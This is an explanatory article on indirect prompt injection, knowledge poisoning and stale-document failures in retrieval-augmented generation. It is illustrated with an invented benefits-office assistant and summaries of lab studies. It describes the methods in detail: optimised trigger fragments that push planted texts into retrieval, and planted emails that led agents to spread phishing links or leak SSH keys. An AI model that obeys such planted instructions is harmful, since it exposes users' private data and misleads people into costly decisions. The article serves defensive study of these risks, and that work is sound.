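# Indirect prompt injection and outdated retrieval in RAG systems: risks to privacy and to decisions

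## How retrieval-augmented generation works, and how documents can make it fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents, called its corpus, for material relevant to a question. It passes what it finds to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which uses those documents to answer. The corpus can be a company's files, a mailbox, a government website or the open web, so the model is not limited to what it learned in training.

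The answer then depends on the retrieved documents, which can cause failures in two ways. An attacker can plant a text containing instructions, which the model follows as though its operator had written them. These instructions can make the model send private data to a stranger or change its answer to suit the attacker. Even without an attacker, the system can retrieve a genuine document that is out of date, and the model repeats what it says. This can lead someone to give up a payment they are entitled to.

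### Why systems retrieve

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under its present name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued that a language model's knowledge is hard to revise, that its answers are hard to trace to a source, and that it sometimes makes facts up (hallucination). They connected a text-generating model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words. Replacing the copy updates such a system without changing the model.

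They tested this on 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, with questions of the form "Who is the President of Peru?" Given the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and given the 2018 copy, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy collapsed: 12% for the 2016 leaders with the newer copy, and 4% for the 2018 leaders with the older one. Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage, and it is one. But the 4% is also an early measurement of the trouble with outdated documents. A system with a corpus two years old, asked who held office now, was nearly always wrong. (They picked only posts that had changed hands, so the figure does not describe ordinary questions.)

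The case for retrieval has changed little since. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) still gives hallucination and knowledge frozen at the training date as reasons for it. It adds that people want answers from documents no model should have seen in training, such as personal email, medical records, a firm's internal papers, and the evidence in a lawsuit. This use also creates the privacy risk, because it gives a model access to documents their owners keep private.

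RAG is now widely used. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "de facto industry standard" for user-facing language applications. AI summaries at the top of search results work on the same principle, and three-quarters of online adults in the UK read them at least sometimes, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom cited in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). That post announced GOV.UK Chat, a RAG assistant that answers the British public's questions from official guidance. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Since its quiet release in March 2026, demand has been strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits, where the rules change often and a wrong answer can cost money.

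### From the question to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits each document into chunks, because a whole manual is too long to search precisely. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chunk that is too large buries its central point, while one that is too small breaks up the meaning. A chunk might keep an income limit but lose the heading that gave the year. GOV.UK Chat splits pages at their headings and keeps those headings with each chunk. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the technology department's public record of the system, roughly 100,000 pages became about 700,000 chunks.

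An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. When a question arrives, the same model embeds the question. The retriever, the component that ranks documents, compares the two lists. The most widely used measure, according to Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, is cosine similarity:

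$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here q is the embedding of the question and d that of the document. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths as arrows in space, so that only their directions affect the score, which lies between −1 and 1. For example, with embeddings of only two numbers, a question at (1, 2) and a document at (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while a document at (2, −1) is at a right angle to the question and scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.

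The formula is older than embeddings and also works with weighted word counts. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which uses such counts, the query "sweet love" gives the document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" a score of 0.747 and "Sweet sorrow" a score of 0.0779. With either method, the score measures how closely a document resembles the question, not whether the document is true or still applies.

The retriever passes on the K best documents, known as the top K. Chang and colleagues use K = 5 in their experiments; Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 and 10. Many systems add a reranker, a component that reorders the retrieved documents before they reach the model. It may compare the question with each chunk more closely, or use information about the documents. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a reranker that weights documents by type to rank more current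 content higher.

Finally, the system combines the operator's instructions, the question and the retrieved documents into the context, which is all the text the model gets for one answer. The model then generates a reply from this text.

The original design handled this last step differently, and the difference bears on how much damage one document can do. In one of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built, the model considered each retrieved document separately, and the system then combined the results:

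$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top }K} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

The probability of answer y to question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved documents z, with more weight given to documents that better match the question. In the workflow that Mu and colleagues describe, which is now the usual one, all K documents go into a single prompt without these weights. A document that barely made the top K appears in full alongside the best match, and its effect on the answer depends on its wording.

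### An example: the benefits office

Suppose a benefits office runs an assistant that answers questions from the office's web pages, and a claimant asks it for the current income limit. The pages include the 2024 rule, which sets the limit at £1,400 a month, and the 2026 rule, which raised it to £1,550 (all numbers here are invented). They also include a notice about the office car park, in which somebody has planted an instruction to the assistant.

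| Document | Similarity to the question | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rule (£1,400) | 0.86 | reaches the model | reaches the model |
| 2026 rule (£1,550) | 0.84 | left out | reaches the model |
| Car-park notice with an instruction | 0.30 | left out | left out |

At K = 1, the model receives only the 2024 rule. It answers £1,400 and cites a real official page. A claimant who earns £1,500 concludes that she earns too much, although she qualifies under the rule in force. The model has not made anything up, and the retriever has worked as designed. The two rules are nearly identical, so a gap of 0.02 may come from a minor difference in wording. The 2024 page could even contain the words "current income limit", which were accurate when written.

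Raising K to 2 makes a correct answer possible but not certain, because the retriever now returns both rules and the model has to work out which one applies. If the chunks still include their dates, the model can use them to help it choose. If splitting removed the dates, the model has two official figures and no way to choose between them.

The car-park notice doesn't reach the model at either setting, and in a corpus of thousands of chunks, many other pages would score between 0.30 and 0.84. Chang and colleagues found that text planted without regard to likely questions is rarely retrieved, so the attacker has to make the page resemble the question. If the same instruction is in a page about income limits that scores 0.85, then at K = 2 the model receives the 2024 rule and the planted page. The planted page displaces the 2026 rule, the only document with the right figure, perhaps without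 the attacker intending it.

### Planted documents and outdated ones

In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the operator's. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the system retrieves, and the model follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) write in *Not what you've signed up for* that people had previously assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. They showed that an attacker could instead leave text where a model was likely to find it, and they demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built themselves. The text might be on a web page, in an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or in a file. It need not be visible to the victim. Bing Chat could pick up instructions that were invisible on the page it was summarising.

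The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its guide to attacks on AI, defines direct prompt injection as an attack by the system's primary user, and indirect prompt injection as an attack by a third party who controls a resource that the system reads. In an indirect attack, the primary user is often the victim. Both forms are possible because a model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

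In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants false statements, rather than instructions, for the model to repeat. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind on RAG. In the benefits office example, the attacker would plant a forged page giving the income limit as £900. Sources classify these attacks differently. NIST lists the poisoning of a knowledge base among the techniques of indirect prompt injection, while *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by where the attacker first intervenes, and so puts some planted documents that contain commands under poisoning. It is still useful to separate false statements from instructions, because a filter that looks for commands may catch an instruction, but a forged income limit has the same form as a true one.

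An outdated document is genuine, but its once-correct content no longer applies. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) distinguishes such documents from attacks, because nobody need have fabricated anything and the document does harm only because the conditions under which it held have changed. The paper gives each document a validity period, the span of time in which its content applies. For example, a legal summary of the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies, was sound for four decades but became misleading in 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine.

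A document is therefore outdated only relative to a question. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) separates questions about the present ("Who is the President of the USA?") from questions that name their own time ("Who was the President of the USA in 2023?"). The claimant who wants the current limit needs the 2026 rule, but someone appealing against a 2024 decision probably needs the 2024 rule. An office that deleted the 2024 rule to protect the claimant from an outdated answer would fail the person making the appeal.

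Mu and colleagues name two conditions that a poisoned text must meet. It has to resemble the question closely enough to rank in the top K, and it has to sway the model once it is in the context. An attacker has to craft a text that does both, but the 2024 rule already does, because an official wrote it to answer exactly this question in the office's style. Checking where a document came from would stop the forged page but not the old rule.

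### The harms

The most obvious harm is the disclosure of private data. Exfiltration means sending such data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. In one of NIST's examples, an injected instruction causes an assistant built into an email program to forward messages to the attacker's inbox. NIST also notes that users can sometimes extract sensitive material from the context just by asking for it, without any planted text.

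How much a RAG system can leak depends on what it can reach. The makers of GOV.UK Chat started with more than 700,000 pages and removed unsuitable content and the types of document likely to contain personal data, which left about 100,000 in its corpus. A benefits assistant that also searches claimants' files can leak far more private information than one that searches only published rules. The exposure is greater still with agentic RAG, in which the model decides what to search next and may use other tools, because an injected instruction can then trigger both the search through the files and the message that sends the results out. Ammann and colleagues call indirect injection particularly critical where the model can act on other systems.

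A system can also harm someone by using false or outdated personal data about them. Suppose a caseworker asks what a claimant earns, and the retriever returns a payslip from a job she left last year, or a letter planted by an attacker that alleges undeclared income. This can harm the claimant even if no data leaks, and the caseworker may be entitled to see the file. Because the caseworker is the one using the assistant, the claimant may never see the answer that counted against her, so she has little chance to correct it.

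A person who trusts the answer may also make a poor decision, as the claimant does when she reads £1,400 and does not apply. When an attacker causes this, NIST classes it as an integrity violation, separate from a compromise of privacy. NIST's scheme covers only attacks, so it does not include a claimant misled by the genuine 2024 rule, although her loss is the same.

Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that citing sources may lead people to rely on a system too much. Citations can also help users catch errors. GOV.UK Chat links to the pages behind each answer and reminds users to check them, which DSIT says should reduce the risk of inaccurate answers. Users who follow a link can see if the model has misreported its source, but they may not be able to tell if the source is out of date. In the benefits office at K = 1, the claimant who follows the link finds the same £1,400 on an official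 page, and has no reason to doubt the figure unless someone has marked the page as superseded.

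## Why planted text can command a model, and why similarity search ignores dates

Two weaknesses of RAG can be deduced from its design alone. First, a model that receives instructions and documents together has no guaranteed way to distinguish them. Second, a retriever that ranks only by similarity cannot distinguish a current rule from an expired one.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for mixing trusted and untrusted text in this way. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow any instructions that reach them, whether or not these came from the operator.

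Willison named the problem after SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and a badly written program lets the database run it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. SQL injection can be prevented with parameterised queries, which keep a user's input separate from the command so that the database never runs it. This works because databases already handle commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction between the two to enforce. If a job applicant hides "approve this CV for interview" in a CV, the recruiter's model may act on it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with fewer powers can trick into using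 its powers for them, and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete cure.

That is an argument from how models are built, and it leaves open whether training could teach a model a distinction it was not built with. To test this, one needs a definition of success. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model g as a function with two slots, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task s, some data d and a short extra instruction x, which they call a probe, and put the probe first in one slot and then in the other:

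$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\;D\big(g(s,\;x+d),\;\;g(s+x,\;d)\big)$$

D measures how much the model's outputs differ between the two placements, and the expectation 𝔼 averages this difference over many examples. A model that joins the text in its two slots scores 0 because it receives the same text either way, while a model that never treats data as instructions would score high.

Zverev and colleagues tested models with probes, which are instructions whose answers are easy to spot in the output. In one example, the model must judge the sentiment of a business report, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has executed the probe. Their practical score counts only the probes that a model executes when they appear in the instructions, and measures the share it leaves alone when they appear in the data. Nine models scored between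 13% and 73% with ordinary prompts, and the larger or newer models within a family tended to do worse. These models are now old, and the test was somewhat unfair to them because it put the data in the user's turn, which developers train models to obey.

A user may not even want complete separation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on the context. An email is data when the user asks for a summary, but the user might also ask the assistant to do what the email requests. The benefits office's own pages are full of commands, such as "send us your last three payslips", which the model should pass on to the claimant rather than carry out. To do this, it has to work out who each command is for, and an attacker can write text that makes this difficult.

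Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the argument into a theorem. Inside a model, each token has an embedding of its own, and the word "send" has the same one in the operator's instructions as in a planted page. Suppose an ideal observer has to guess from the model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted, when both cases are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

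$$P_e=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical patterns to 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer is wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention, partly because training covers finitely many examples and an attacker has infinitely many ways to encode a text.

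The theorem is weaker than it sounds. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but a model bases its decisions on later representations that also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume without proof that these overlap too. Even if they do, the error could be tiny. Developers can also change the embeddings. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens, which lowered attack success rates, but not to zero.

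### A boundary outside the model

Pant and colleagues' theorem excludes systems in which a separate program decides which actions to allow. David C recommends this design, with deterministic code limiting what the model can do, and repeats the rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the benefits assistant could do only what a member of the public can do while it reads a page that anyone can edit, so it could not open claimants' files or send email from the office's account. A planted instruction might still take over the model, but it would not give the attacker any additional access.

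This is a good defense against leaks, but it makes an assistant much less useful if it has to read strangers' emails and private files in the same task. It protects decisions less well. A program outside the model can block an email to an unknown address without understanding the email, but to block a false income limit it would have to know the correct limit. The claimant receives whatever answer the model writes after reading the planted page.

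### What a leak requires

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A system that combines all three lets an attacker steal data. One can test whether each is necessary by removing it and checking whether data can still leak.

An attacker can steal private data only if it is in the model's context, which includes the user's question as well as any retrieved documents. Few systems keep all private data out of that context. Even a benefits assistant that searches only public rules may receive a claimant's earnings, illness or address in her question.

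An outsider can plant an instruction only if the system reads untrusted content, so a leak by indirect prompt injection requires such content. Leaks can also happen in other ways, such as the one NIST describes in which a user asks for sensitive material. Untrusted content is hard to keep out because even sources that look internal can contain it. Anyone who knows a mailbox's address, for example, can add a document to it.

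Even if the model collects the data, the attacker receives it only if the model has a way to send it out. Willison counts loading an image or offering the user a link to click as ways out, because a web request can carry data. The model's answer is another if the attacker can read it, for example in a shared channel. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks he had collected, usually by blocking the way out, which suggests that this condition is the easiest of the three to remove.

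So Willison's three conditions, if read broadly, are all necessary for this kind of leak, but they are not sufficient. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which covers models with a hidden malicious policy, lists five conditions: a secret, a trigger that activates, authority to act, a permitted path out, and an adversary able to receive the result. Authority is a useful addition. If the assistant may only draft an email and a caseworker has to press "send", Willison's three conditions hold, but the leak also requires the caseworker's mistake. Untrusted content alone is enough for an injection that only changes an answer.

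### The chance of harm

Mu and colleagues' two conditions for a poisoned text, that it ranks in the top K and that it sways the model, become the first two factors of a product:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{followed}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{damage}\mid\text{followed})$$

The bar means "given that". The third factor covers whether the data then gets out, or someone acts on the false answer and is harmed as a result.

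Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and somebody plants one page containing a malicious instruction (all figures in this example are invented). The page reaches the model for 1 question in 500, or 20 a day. The model follows the instruction in 5% of those cases, or once a day, and one time in five this does damage. The chance of harm per question is 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00002, which at 10,000 questions a day means one harmful answer every five days on average. If each question were an independent draw, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 30 days would be 99.8%, and one may be enough to leak private files.

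| Case | P(retrieved) | P(followed) | P(damage) | Harmful answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page on a rare subject | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Same instruction in a page about income limits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Rare subject, wording that always works | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Genuine but outdated 2024 rule | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |

The outdated rule is "followed" when the model repeats the old figure as current. This can do more harm than the first planted page, because people often ask the question that the rule answers.

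The multiplication is always correct, but its factors stay stable only while nobody adapts to them. An attacker who learns which questions are common will write about those, as in the second row. The middle factor is even less dependable, because 5% can describe two situations. Every planted text might work one time in twenty, since models do not respond identically each time, or one text in twenty might always work and the rest never. In the second situation, an attacker who can try a few dozen wordings will probably find one that always works, which moves the risk from the table's first row to its third. Wording does matter this much, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rates ranged from 2% to 70%, depending on how far the model mistook the planted text for its user's. David C's advice to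 log failed tool calls is useful here, because an attacker who is still searching for the right wording leaves failures behind.

The operator can also change the factors, sometimes without noticing. Raising K gives a planted page more chances to reach the model. Connecting the assistant to email can immediately raise the third factor, even if the corpus and the model stay the same.

### Why two versions of a rule have nearly the same embedding

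In the benefits office's two income rules, the changed figure is only a small part of the text that goes into each embedding. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, describe the same problem in the French tax code, where successive versions of an article often differ by a single rate and are each other's nearest neighbours. Article 219 set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The code's articles have 5.69 versions on average, and the one on tax-exempt income has 94.

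Training contributes to the problem. Developers train embedding models mainly to place texts about the same thing close together, and Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) believe this is why the models neglect numbers. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, they tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The right answer scored higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and results for four-digit numbers were no better than guessing. Years have four digits too, but the researchers left out date comparisons, so the results only hint that the models neglect years as well.

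A similarity threshold cannot separate updates from repetitions, so a system cannot identify new versions just by flagging incoming text that closely matches stored text. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this approach on 98 labelled pairs of statements. Statements that contradicted the original had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.812, and statements that paraphrased it averaged 0.800. A contradiction can be a smaller edit than a paraphrase, as when "port 8000" becomes "port 8080". These results illustrate the problem, but the sample is small, Yadav sells a competing product, and a gap of 0.012 does not show that contradictions are generally closer to the original.

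### Date of writing, date of indexing and validity period

A better embedding model would still not solve the problem, because a document has several dates and most of them lie outside its text. Suppose the benefits office moved its website in May 2026 and indexed the old pages again:

| | Written | Indexed | Validity period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rule (£1,400) | November 2023 | May 2026 | April 2024 to March 2026 |
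| 2026 rule (£1,550) | January 2026 | February 2026 | from April 2026 |

In June 2026, a system that ranks the most recently indexed page first returns the 2024 rule. A system that ranks the most recently written page first returns the correct rule in June, but in March it would have returned a limit that was not yet in force. Cymbler and colleagues' corpus contains articles that take effect as late as 2031. Ranking by date can also displace the relevant document, as *When Old Facts Return* (2026) notes about sorting by indexing time.

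Database designers have long separated valid time, when a fact holds, from transaction time, when the system recorded it; Yadav traces the distinction to work from 1985. A correction the office records in June may describe what the limit was in March. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) therefore allows later records as evidence about an earlier date, but excludes facts that became valid only after that date, however similar they are to the question. For legal rules, de Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, divides valid time further, separating the date a rule enters into force from the date it begins to apply, which may be later or, for a retroactive rule, earlier.

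None of these dates can be determined from a similarity score. If an office republishes the same page word for word each year, every copy has the same embedding, so the embedding cannot contain the date of writing. Indexing a page again also leaves its embedding unchanged. For the validity period, Ahmed and colleagues define g(t) as 1 if the document applies on day t and 0 if it does not. When the claimant asks the same question on 31 March and 1 April 2026, the 2024 rule scores 0.86 on both days because neither text has changed. But g drops from 1 to 0, so whether the rule applies cannot be calculated from the score alone.

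An embedding may reflect a date stated on a page, such as "from April 2026". But cosine similarity gives the same score in whichever order two texts are compared, so, as *TEMPS* (2026) observes, it cannot express a one-way relation such as a day falling within a year. Pages also rarely show that they no longer apply, because a repeal is usually a separate act in a separate document. De Martim argues that a system has to record such events, since it cannot infer them from how similar embeddings are.

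Storing every version with its dates is not always enough either. The clause on the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has kept the same wording since 1988. But binding decisions in 1991, 2009, 2016 and 2019 changed whether it allows imprisonment after a second conviction but before the final appeal. A retriever could return the correct text, in its only version, and still mislead someone about what the law was in 2017.

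### The sizes of the probabilities

These arguments show that certain failures are possible and that certain signals cannot prevent them, but not how often the failures happen. When Zverev and colleagues reworded the prompt around the same test, GPT-4's separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, so the share of probes it wrongly executed fell from about 79% to about 5%. (GPT-4 had also helped to write the test, which may have favoured it.) The tokens still formed a single sequence, with no more of an enforced boundary than before, and the theory predicts neither number. It also cannot predict how often an old rule outranks a new one, because that depends on how many old versions an office keeps and how people phrase their questions. The three factors therefore have to be measured, and each measurement holds only for the model, corpus and attacker used.

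## Laboratory experiments on planted instructions

In a laboratory test, researchers plant the malicious text themselves, so they can count how often the retriever returns it and how often the model then acts on it. Most studies report a single attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows and controls in the test, and some studies exclude retrieval from it.

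### Five false texts for each question

*PoisonedRAG* tested false statements rather than instructions, but later experiments on both reused much of its design. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five short texts to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model. In the simpler version, which requires no knowledge of the retriever, each text is a copy of the question followed by about 30 words supporting the false answer. The copied question raises the text's similarity score, and the words after it mislead the model.

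The researchers tried this on 100 questions for each of three corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each. With K = 5 and Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without the attack, it answered 70% to 83% correctly.

They also planted other kinds of text, which helps to separate retrieval from persuasion. These are the results for one corpus, Natural Questions, again with five texts per question:

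| Planted text | Share of the five texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by a false passage | 96% | 97% |

The retriever always returned the passages that contained only the question, but these gave the model no false answer to repeat. The instruction reached the model more often than the false passage did but succeeded slightly less often. PaLM 2 was therefore at least as easy to mislead with a plausible statement as with an instruction.

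The high success rates are partly due to the number of planted texts. The attacker planted five and the retriever returned five, so at 96% retrieval the model had almost no genuine documents to compare them with. In the benefits office at K = 2, two forged pages that score above 0.86 would displace both the 2024 and the 2026 rule. When Chang and colleagues repeated the attack with one planted text per question, it succeeded 58% of the time against Llama 2, compared with 97% for five texts. Other researchers have since designed attacks that use a single text. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes one that also works on questions whose answer combines several facts.

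The attack also works on models newer than PaLM 2. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, reran it on eight models with public weights, most of them newer, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and it succeeded between 77% and 100% of the time.

### Tests that assume retrieval

*PoisonedRAG* measured whether malicious texts were retrieved, but many early experiments on planted instructions simply assumed that the malicious text was in the context. According to Chang and colleagues, some researchers put it in the user's latest email and then had the user ask for a reply to that email. Others built a corpus around a single malicious text, or required the user's question to contain special words chosen by the attacker.

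Such a test measures how often the model follows a planted instruction it has received, and assumes that the instruction is always retrieved. For the invented page that reached the model for 1 question in 500, this would overstate the risk by a factor of 500. Chang and colleagues tested the assumption by planting ordinary malicious text, not written to resemble the question, in 11 public corpora. The retriever never returned it in the top five results.

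### Getting one text into the top five

Chang and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, then looked for a way past this obstacle. They divide the planted text into an attack fragment, which contains the malicious instruction, and a trigger fragment, a few words in front of it whose only purpose is to get the whole text into the top K. The attacker can write any instruction first and then search for a trigger that suits it. The text reaches the model if

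$$\mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,a)\big)>s_K(q)$$

E turns a text into its embedding, q is the question, x is the trigger fragment, a is the attack fragment, and ‖ joins the two fragments. The threshold s_K(q) is the score of the K-th best genuine document. In the benefits office with K = 2, that document is the 2026 rule, so a planted page must score above 0.84.

The attacker cannot see the corpus and so does not know the threshold, which makes the best plan to raise the similarity as high as possible. Chang and colleagues do this with the cross-entropy method, an established search technique. A program generates thousands of random word sequences, uses the embedding model to score each one together with the attack fragment, and keeps the best. It then makes their tokens more likely in the next round. The attacker needs only the public service that sells embeddings, not access to the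 model's internals. The search makes at most 150,000 requests, which cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's small embedding model and $0.76 with the most expensive model they tried.

They tested the method on 100 questions from each of the 11 corpora, planting one text per question. The corpora range from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and include financial questions, medical research and fact-checking. On seven of them, a trigger of five to ten tokens put the planted text in the top five results almost every time. The rate was lower on MS MARCO (web passages) and ArguAna (arguments), where triggers of about 15 tokens typically brought it above 80% and sometimes to 90%. On ArguAna, putting the question itself in front of the instruction, as *PoisonedRAG* did with its false passages, worked only about 20% of the time.

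The paper's summary reports near-100% retrieval across 11 corpora and 8 embedding models. The researchers left most combinations untested, because they tested the 11 corpora with only one embedding model and the 8 models on only one corpus. On that corpus, larger and newer embedding models were no safer than small ones.

The size of a corpus made no visible difference either, but how well the genuine documents already matched the question did. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average score of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A subject that many pages cover well is therefore harder to attack. If the benefits office keeps five old versions of its income rule online, all scoring around 0.85, a planted page is harder to get retrieved, but the claimant is also more likely to receive an outdated figure.

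### What the attacker has to know

The method builds each trigger for one question, so the attacker has to guess what people will ask. This is easy for a public service, where thousands of claimants want to know the current income limit. The guess doesn't have to match the exact wording, because rephrasing the questions lowered retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most corpora. Guessing what one person will ask about their own files is much harder, so an attacker who wants a particular caseworker's documents might do better to target a routine request, such as a summary of recent messages about a common subject.

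The attacker also has to know, or guess, which embedding model the system uses. A trigger built with one small open model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Triggers built with OpenAI's model worked an average of 74% of the time across the models tested.

Chang and colleagues tested only systems that retrieve by embeddings alone, without a reranker or keyword search. They acknowledge that either addition might weaken the attack. GOV.UK Chat has a reranker, so their retrieval rates do not apply to it directly.

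### One email in a mailbox

Retrieving a planted instruction only matters if the model then follows it. To test both steps, Chang and colleagues used the mailbox of an employee of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions that this person might ask about their mail. The researchers planted one malicious email for each question and ran every test five times. The assistant being tested could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run programs.

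The table gives the results for emails that combined the optimised trigger with a copy of the question. The retriever returned nearly all of these emails, so the differences in the results come almost entirely from how the models handled them.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Make the assistant give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
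| Leak keys by running a program, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Leak keys by running a program, several agents | 80% | 36% |

The keys are SSH keys, files that let their owner log in to other computers. In the last row, the assistant consists of several agents, each a language model with its own task. One reads the mail and another runs programs. The user asked only an ordinary question about work, and GPT-4o leaked the keys in 80% of these trials ("over 80%" in the paper's summary).

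When the same model worked alone, it almost never ran the program. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that runs programs never sees the malicious email and assumes that the code it receives from a teammate is safe. If so, the system lost track of where the code came from. Under the rule that David C repeats, the code would have run with only the privileges of the stranger who sent the email, so it could not have read the keys.

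GPT-4o refused most often when the instruction looked dangerous and almost always complied when it resembled office work, such as sending a link to colleagues. A model's chance of following a planted instruction therefore depends on what the instruction looks like. An assistant that resists obviously malicious code may still forward a claimant's payslip, because forwarding documents is one of its routine tasks.

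The researchers also ran the tests with the malicious text already in the context, as earlier studies had done. With several agents, GPT-4o then leaked the keys in 58% of trials, compared with 80% when the email had to be retrieved first. The model may also treat a text written to resemble the question as more relevant once it is retrieved. These figures are rough because the tests used only ten questions from one mailbox, but they suggest that skipping retrieval can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

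### Attackers who control more than a document

Wang and colleagues tested an attack that does not require guessing the user's question. The attacker plants five passages that give a false answer to one chosen question, then adds a hidden instruction to whatever the user types, telling the model to answer the chosen question instead. Because the retriever searches with the altered message, it returns the planted passages, which supply the false answer. Across eight models and three corpora, the system gave the attacker's answer between 89% and 100% of the time.

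This attack is harder to carry out in practice than on paper, because altering the user's message requires a compromised browser extension or control of a server between the user and the model. Someone with that access can already read everything the user types, so the private data is exposed before the model does anything. The answer would also often look strange. Because the attack replaces the user's question with another, a claimant who asks about the income limit might receive the name of a film director. The high rates also rest on only three pairs of question and false answer, since Wang and colleagues chose one pair per corpus.

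The attack shows how instructions and false statements can support each other. A model may ignore an instruction that nothing else in its context supports, or a false passage that is irrelevant to the question. Together, an instruction and a false statement give the model a task and evidence for completing it.

An attacker can also tamper with the instructions that operators or users copy from one another. In *AIP*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) altered reusable prompts, which people often share publicly and rarely check, so that the retriever returned what the attacker wanted. The prompts otherwise worked normally, and the attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases. A benefits office that checked every page in its corpus could still copy such a prompt from a public template.

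### Agents that search more than once

In agentic RAG, the model can search again if a page does not fit the question, so a single planted text has less control over the result. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two agent designs, each with two models. Simpler attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time on the design built for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On the other design, which used ordinary models, they succeeded up to 46% of the time.

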